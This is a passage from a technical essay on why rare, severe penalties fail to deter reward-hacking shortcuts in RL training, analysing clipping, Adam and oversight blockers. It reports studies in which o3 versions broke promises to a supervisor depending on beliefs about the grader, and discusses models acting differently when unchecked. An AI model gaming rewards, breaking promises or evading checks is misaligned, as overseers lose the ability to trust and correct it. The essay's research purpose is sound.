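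Some limit is necessary when trainers reuse data. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit, largely because it did far worse than the random policy on one task. Fan and colleagues removed clipping and the ratio while training a 14-billion-parameter model, and training became unstable within 25 steps.

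Removing only the upper limit for positive advantages, while keeping the ratio, also made training unstable after about 80 steps. Training stayed stable when Fan and colleagues removed both the limit and the ratio for positive advantages, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient, and kept the usual clipping for negative ones. Peak accuracy on AIME 2024 was then 51.2%, up from 47.7% with clipping on both sides. This clearly helps in mathematics, but it makes a rare penalty less effective, because an unchecked shortcut can then gain probability without limit while a catch can still remove only about a fifth of it. *DAPO*, the baseline in that comparison, also allows larger increases than decreases, with an upper limit of 0.28 and a lower one of 0.2. If every batch moved the policy to the limit, 53% of batches would need to contain a catch to keep the shortcut from growing.

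### The gap above the clip, and dual clipping

PPO sets no upper limit on ρ when the advantage is negative. If an action has become five times as likely since the batch was collected, a penalty on it has five times its normal effect on the objective. The ratio can grow this large when other samples in the batch reward the same action, or when the samples come from a much older policy. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that GSPO also sets no upper limit on its ratio when the advantage is negative.

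Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the problem while training a program to play the video game *Honor of Kings* on samples from many past policies. Their solution, dual clipping, replaces the objective for negative advantages with

max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), cA)

They set c to 3. The program won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but they didn't test dual clipping separately. Also in 2019, Abdi, Malakoutian and colleagues added a similar upper limit in *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics*, while training a policy to control 210 simulated muscle fibers around the spine.

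Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, lower the limit to 1.2. With ρ = 5 and an advantage of −1, the objective is −5 in PPO, −3 with Ye and colleagues' limit and −1.2 with Liu and Chen's. Both limits remove the penalty's effect here rather than shrink it, because the objective is constant once ρ exceeds the limit, so its gradient is zero. Fan and colleagues' formula likewise gives a token zero capacity once its probability is more than c times its old value.

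This weakens deterrence. A penalized action most needs correcting when it has just become much more likely, but dual clipping then removes the penalty's effect on the update until a new batch resets the ratio.

Liu and Chen have good reason to accept that, because in GRPO a wrong answer's negative advantage also applies to its sound reasoning steps, so large updates can suppress useful behavior. They measured ratios above 1.2 for only 0.215% of tokens, but the largest ratio was about 40. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and sampled 64 answers to each test problem.

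| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual clipping, c = 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| Upper limit of 1.2 on penalized tokens | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| Liu and Chen's full method | 38.3% | 70.3% |

The full method also stops learning from a rewarded token once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The standard setting of c = 3 barely helped, and most of the gain came from the tighter limit. The rewards were 0 or 1, so the harmful updates came from large ratios rather than large penalties.

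### Gradient-norm clipping

The next limit applies to the gradient of the whole batch. If g is the list of slopes for all the weights and ‖g‖ is its length, gradient-norm clipping replaces g with

g × min(1, L/‖g‖)

where L is the longest gradient the trainer allows, often 0.5 in PPO code and 1 for language models. The direction stays the same, but every component shrinks by the same factor, including those that come from samples with no penalty.

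This example uses the same batch of 64 answers, with 32 shortcuts, one catch and no advantage normalization. It adds a second weight that controls skill at the task, and the other lessons in the batch give that weight a gradient of 0.3. The table uses L = 0.5.

| Penalty size F | Shortcut weight, before clipping | Shortcut weight, after | Skill weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.23 | +0.23 | 0.30 |
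| 100 | −0.54 | −0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | −7.6 | −0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | −7,812 | −0.50 | 0.00002 |

Raising F from 1,000 to 1,000,000 does not make the update discourage the shortcut any more strongly, and it prevents the policy from learning about the task from that batch.

The limit can also reverse the sign of the average update. The 72% of batches with no catch push toward the shortcut by 0.25, which is too small to be clipped. The other 28% push away from it by only 0.5 after clipping. The average is therefore about +0.04 instead of −2.25, and the model learns to take the shortcut.

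Setting L to 1 turns the average negative at first. But catches become rarer as the model improves, and each still counts for no more than 1, so training would hold the shortcut rate near 30%. If ordinary gradients are also longer than L, every batch's gradient is clipped to the same length, and the model tends to move in whichever direction most batches push it.

Like advantage normalization, gradient-norm clipping shrinks the updates from batches that contain catches and leaves other updates unchanged. A trainer can avoid this by setting the clipping threshold L above the gradient norm that a genuine catch produces, but then clipping no longer limits the update from a false catch of the same size.

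### Adam's limit on a single penalty

The last limit comes from the optimizer. Schulman and colleagues recommend Adam for PPO, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed so that the size of a step depends very little on the size of the gradient. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by

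−α × m / √v

where α is the learning rate. (A correction for the first steps of training and a tiny constant in the denominator make no difference here.) The default settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If every gradient is ten times larger, m and √v both grow tenfold and the step stays the same.

Suppose a weight has had no gradient for a long time, and then a penalty produces a gradient of size M. This makes m equal to 0.1M and v equal to 0.001M², so the size of the step is

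α × 0.1M / √(0.001M²) = 3.16α

M cancels out. Kingma and Ba give this as the upper bound on any step at these settings and note that steps are normally no larger than about the learning rate.

The penalty keeps moving the weight after the first step, because m retains 90% of its value each time. Meanwhile √v shrinks by only 0.05% per step. Each later movement is therefore about 0.9005 times the one before, and the total is

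3.16α / (1 − 0.9005) ≈ 32α

At a learning rate of 0.01, one catch would therefore lower the log-odds by at most 0.32 and take the shortcut rate from 50% to 42%, whereas plain gradient descent would take it to 0.7%. A large network's behavior may change more because many weights can move by this much at once, but a larger F would still not move any one of them further.

The bound on the total depends on momentum fading faster than √v. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that if a spike fades from v first, later steps grow with the spike's size. This happens only when β₂ is below β₁², which is 0.81 here. Language-model trainers often set β₂ to 0.95, which is safely above that threshold and tightens the cap to 0.45 times the learning rate in the first step and 5.8 times in total.

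### How a spike slows later learning

F cancels out of the movement but still affects v, which stays high after a spike and shrinks the steps from ordinary gradients. The next table gives the spike's size as a multiple of a weight's usual gradient and uses the default settings.

| Size of the spike | First step, in learning rates | Total movement | Ordinary steps shrink by a factor of | Steps until that factor is below 1.4 |
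|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.9 | 920 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 32 | 32 | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.16 | 32 | 32,000 | 20,700 |

A moderate spike slows learning for roughly a thousand steps, and each tenfold increase in its size adds about 4,600 steps. *SPAM* (2025), a study of gradient spikes in language-model training, tracked both of Adam's averages after an artificial spike. The average gradient recovered in about 50 steps, but the average squared gradient was still too high after 200.

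Adam keeps a separate v for each weight, so weights that the penalty doesn't affect learn at their normal speed. Gradient-norm clipping slows learning for all weights, but only for one step. Combining the two reduces the after-effect, because clipping shrinks the spike before it enters v.

### Rare penalties under Adam

If catches are frequent, v stays nearly constant and the penalty keeps its weight in the average, as it did with PopArt. If catches are thousands of steps apart, v falls between them, and ordinary updates return to full size before the next catch.

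Suppose a weight gets the same small gradient toward the shortcut at every step, except at regular intervals, when a catch produces a gradient in the opposite direction. The table shows how many times the size of an ordinary gradient the catch's gradient must be for the catches to cancel out the steps toward the shortcut.

| Steps between catches | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
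| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 290,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 44 million |

A severe enough penalty still works in this idealized case, but the catch itself never moves the weight by more than 32 times the learning rate. The additional severity works by keeping v so high that the weight barely responds to the gains between catches, or to anything else. Real gradients are noisy, which would change the exact figures.

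*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) describes the general problem. In some tasks, a few batches produce large, informative gradients, but Adam's averaging makes their influence die out too quickly. The paper gives a simple problem on which Adam provably fails to reach the single best solution, and concludes that an optimizer needs "long-term memory" of past gradients to guarantee convergence. A longer memory would help preserve the average when a penalty is rare, but one enormous penalty would then slow learning for even longer.

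### With every earlier cap removed

Suppose a trainer removes every cap before this stage, so that the reward, the value target and the advantage all include the full penalty. The table shows how often a policy that starts at a 50% shortcut rate takes the shortcut after being caught once. All rows assume ordinary gradients of about 0.25, and all except the row with many small steps use a learning rate of 0.01.

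| Limit on the update | F = 1,000 | F = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ratio clipping, one gradient step | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ratio clipping, many small steps | 40% | 40% |
| Gradient norm of at most 0.5 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Adam, including later momentum | 42% | 42% |
| Gradient norm of at most 0.5, then Adam | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Ratio clipping is the easiest of these limits to avoid, since it has no effect when the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch. The trainer can also raise the gradient clipping limit. Adam's cap is harder to remove, because a higher learning rate enlarges every update, not just the penalty's. The trainer could switch to plain gradient descent, which restores the full jump to 0.7%, or keep Adam and make sure catches occur at least every few hundred steps. If catches are that frequent, a larger F still has more weight in the long-run average, although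 no single catch moves the policy very far.

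## Rare, severe penalties when nothing caps them

If a trainer removes every cap, a penalty of any size affects the weights at full strength. Larger penalties can then make up, on average, for less frequent checking, as Becker's argument requires. But a program learns from individual outcomes, and it needs more of them to estimate the average when catches are rarer.

### What rarity costs

Let D = pF, the expected penalty for one shortcut, which Becker's enforcer holds constant. With probability p, a shortcut adds −F × ∇log π to the bare policy-gradient update, so the penalty's share of the average gradient is −D × ∇log π for any p. The noise depends on the second moment, which is the average squared size of that contribution:

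p × F² × ‖∇log π‖² = (D²/p) × ‖∇log π‖²

Checking a tenth as often therefore makes the second moment ten times larger. Averaging over n shortcuts divides the variance by n, so the number of shortcuts needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/p.

D is 10 throughout the table. The fifth column gives the number of shortcuts after which the average reward typically lies two standard errors below zero, and the sixth gives the expected number of catches among those shortcuts.

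| Check probability p | Penalty size F | Average reward | Standard deviation of one outcome | Shortcuts needed | Catches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −9.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −9.1 | 30 | 44 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | −9.0 | 100 | 490 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | −9.0 | 316 | 4,900 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | −9.0 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 5 |

When p is small, the model must be caught about five times to learn the rule, however severe the penalty is. Reducing p therefore doesn't reduce the number of checks this takes, but only spreads them over more shortcuts. A lower p saves the trainer money later, once the model obeys and most checks find nothing.

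A critic can learn the average reward for a situation, but it doesn't remove this noise. Nearly all of the variance comes from which answers the trainer inspects, and the critic can't predict that.

In the bare version of the shortcut example, one catch with F = 1,000 lowers the log-odds of a shortcut by about 5. With F = 10,000 it lowers them by about 50, and a mistaken catch would lower the log-odds of good behavior by as much. To keep the drop at about 5 with F = 10,000, the trainer has to divide the learning rate by ten, which also slows the rest of the model's learning.

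When checks are rare enough, the model may never receive the penalty. If checks catch each shortcut with probability p = 0.0001 and the model takes 10,000 shortcuts during training, there is a 37% chance that checks catch none of them. In that case every shortcut earns 1, and the model learns the same policy whether the penalty F is 10 or 10³⁰.

Learning also slows as the policy takes the shortcut less often, because there are fewer catches to penalize. For a policy with a single weight and small update steps, the shortcut rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so each halving takes about as many answers as all the training before it. Meanwhile, in a neural network, updates from other tasks can push the shared weights back toward the shortcut.

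### Penalties that never quite finished the job

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found this kind of relapse in Atari games. They defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty well above the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no amount of reward could make up for a catastrophe.

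Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received the penalties caused far fewer but never stopped completely. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues studied a Pong agent that received the same penalty while a separate program blocked its catastrophic moves, and counted how many such moves it attempted per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
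|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause of the attempts, because the agent that always took its most likely action made more attempts while it was still learning. The attempts stopped only when learning stopped. Even after the regular agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting the penalty and had to cause new catastrophes to relearn it. The share of observations that were catastrophic fell from about one in 166 early in training to about one in 100,000 later.

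The experiment had some caps, since the Pong and Road Runner agents used Adam and the Space Invaders code clipped rewards to +1 or −1.

### How large is large enough

Two studies calculate how severe a penalty has to be and then test different sizes. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They prove that the best policy is as safe as possible if the penalty for an unsafe ending exceeds

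(R_max − R_min) × L / C

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and L is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. If being caught counts as the unsafe ending in the shortcut example, L = 1 and C = 0.01, so the formula gives 100, while the exact threshold is 99.

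One experiment tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents with small penalties still went into the lava, and agents with large ones took longer to learn.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trained simulated robots not to fall over or hit their heads. They treat a violation as a state the robot can never leave, which costs C at every step. (This C is a penalty, unlike the one above.) If an unavoidable violation always happens within H steps, the robot will prefer safe actions when

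C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106, which adds up to a total penalty of 10.6. This is enough because the penalty only has to cancel the reward the robot could collect in the ten steps before the violation. When Thomas and colleagues tried different fixed values of C, higher values led to substantially fewer violations but slower improvement in the task reward.

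Both experiments show the effect of severity when every violation is penalized. Neither varied the probability of a check, so the 1/p factor is supported by the mathematics rather than by these results.

### When a severe penalty stops the learner from trying

Severe penalties can also make a learner give up on a task it does badly. Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −F for crashing. If it currently crashes on half its trips, staying parked is better for any F above 1. At a crash rate of 10% the threshold is 9, and at 1% it is 99. A car that stays parked gets no practice, so its crash rate doesn't improve.

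Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, discuss this trap as an argument against large collision penalties. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a low penalty that is raised to its proper value as the driving improves.

Their review suggests that designers more often make the opposite mistake. They examined nine published reward functions for driving, and seven gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, by their rough estimate. They analyzed only the reward functions and did not test how cars trained with them would behave.

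*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives collisions a weight of 200 in a simulated city. The penalty for leaving the lane is much smaller, and the paper warns in describing it that excessive punishment can make the car wait for the episode to end. The reward function also subtracts 0.1 at every step to keep the car moving.

The language model also stopped attempting the task, abstaining from every logic puzzle. Severe penalties can also cause instability, as they seem to have done in the hybrid-vehicle tests at the highest penalty multiplier.

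Large penalties therefore worked best when every violation counted and the learner could already find a safe way to do the task. They did worse when the learner was still unskilled or when violations became so rare that it forgot them.

### When an unbounded penalty rewards wrong answers

An unbounded penalty can also encourage the behavior it should prevent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to answer a question and state their confidence, q, that the answer was correct. The reward adds a point for a correct answer to a score for the confidence. Two common scores are

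- the Brier score, −(q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score never subtracts more than 1 point. The logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty, so a wrong answer given with 99.9999% confidence loses 13.8 points, and one given with complete confidence loses infinitely many.

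That looks like a strong deterrent to overconfidence. But consider a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly. With the logarithmic score, its average reward is

0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19

If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns 0 for correctness and loses nothing for its confidence, for a total of 0. The deliberate mistake pays better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier score, the honest guess earns

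0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25

and the deliberate mistake still earns 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | +0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | +0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | +0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | +0.81 | +0.57 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version always gives a higher average reward to the answer more likely to be right, provided the model reports its confidence honestly. More generally, let S(q, c) be the number of points that a proper scoring rule subtracts, and let λ be the reward for a correct answer. Better answers never lower the average reward if

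S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so raising λ reduces the problem but never removes it. With λ = 1, improving an answer lowers the reward until the answer's chance of being right reaches 27%. With λ = 5, that threshold falls to 0.7%.

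A bounded score can fail too if its weight is too large. Multiplying the Brier score by 4 would give the 50% guess an average of −0.5. But if the confidence score is bounded, some finite reward for correctness is always enough to outweigh it.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic and Brier scores on a toy task, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. A 7-billion-parameter model received up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy.

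The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |

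Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy task's instructions also mentioned the invalid answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover the trick itself. The theorem describes which behavior earns the most reward, but a model doesn't always learn that behavior in training.

### Substitutes for a larger penalty

A trainer can strengthen a rare penalty without increasing F. One way is to replay caught shortcuts more often. If the algorithm learns from each catch k times, the shortcut loses to obeying when

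k × F > (1 − p)/p

If a violation is caught with probability p = 0.01, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter it when the learner trains on each caught violation 100 times. This works even if rewards are clipped to [−1, 1], because the extra weight comes from the number of updates. Training on stored violations can also maintain the penalty's effect after the learner has stopped breaking the rule.

Replay doesn't reduce the number of separate catches the learner needs, since 100 copies of one catch contain no new information about how often checks happen. Replay also suits Q-learning better than PPO, because PPO's ratio clip limits how much the agent can learn from one sample. The Space Invaders agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had a replay memory and still kept causing catastrophes, but its penalty was clipped and its memory held only one million of the 2.5 million steps.

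*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two related approaches for human-supervised robots. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward whenever the human takes over, and HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections in two replay memories, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience.

A learned model of the environment could also supply extra examples. Thomas and colleagues' robots took 90% of their training samples from sequences of up to ten steps simulated by such a model, so they could receive many penalties without breaking the rule in the real environment. They performed at least as well as robots trained without a model and committed a fraction of the violations. For rare checks, the model would also have to learn to recognize violations.

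Ending the episode makes the learner lose its future rewards. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by obeying, with γ = 0.99, and can expect to continue indefinitely. Its future is worth 100. If a shortcut adds 1 to a step and a catch ends the episode with no reward, one shortcut changes the expected return by

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is just enough to deter it. The most that the agent can lose is the value of its future. With p = 0.001, the same shortcut would gain 0.9.

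If every step has a negative reward, an agent can do better by ending the episode early, even in an unsafe state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example in which each step has a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Reaching the goal gives a higher total reward than entering the unsafe state only if the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Robots trained with three standard algorithms, two of them designed to respect safety limits, still collided often. Replacing the −1 with a penalty derived from the agent's own value estimates greatly reduced the collisions, though the agent also earned less reward.

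Blocking a violation is the strongest substitute for a severe penalty because the learner never gains from the violation. Saunders and colleagues had a human watch each game for about four and a half hours and replace catastrophic actions with safe ones, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to take over. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one they had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

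In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50. An earlier Blocker failed because dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy part of the level and earn more points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner, a position the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the new Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

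Blocking requires checking every action, which severe penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. A classifier can take over the checks from a human, but it needs examples of catastrophes to learn from. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. With an agent that had already learned to avoid them, it would have taken about 110 days. Labeling therefore takes longer as violations become rarer, as does learning from penalties. Blocking also works only if the overseer can recognize a violation in time to prevent it.

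### Announced penalties

All of these methods rely on the model experiencing penalties, while Becker's offender only has to know p and F. If a model responded to an announced penalty in the same way, the trainer wouldn't need to catch it five times, and no clipping, normalization or optimizer would shrink the announced penalty.

Some models seem to respond to what they believe about their training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. None of the documents showed an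 AI acting on these preferences, and the copies were trained on them by predicting text, without rewards.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, in a task that tempted it to break the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
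| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that a belief about rewards can change behavior without the model experiencing those rewards.

Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded, but not the size of a penalty or the probability of a check. Their results therefore don't show that a larger announced penalty deters more, or that a model multiplies the probability of a check by the size of the penalty. They measured one training run on short tasks, and they needed millions of words of documents to change each model's beliefs. They avoided simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe the statement or might recognize a test.

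The leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even when the prompt specified a large loss of points. This is the closest evidence on stated penalties, and it is discouraging. A more direct test would use documents that state different values of p and F and measure whether violations depend on their product.

Whether the caps matter would depend on why the model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that seek it for another reason, such as avoiding changes to their weights. The caps would matter to a model trying to avoid weight changes, because they limit the update that the penalty causes, but a model that values reward for its own sake might still care about the −1,000 recorded as its reward.

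Deterring a model in this way also requires it to base its behavior on what it expects to be rewarded or penalized for, a trait that trainers have reason to avoid. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and mostly broke it when it believed the opposite. If such a model concluded that nobody would check its answer, it would set p to zero, and no announced value of F would deter it.
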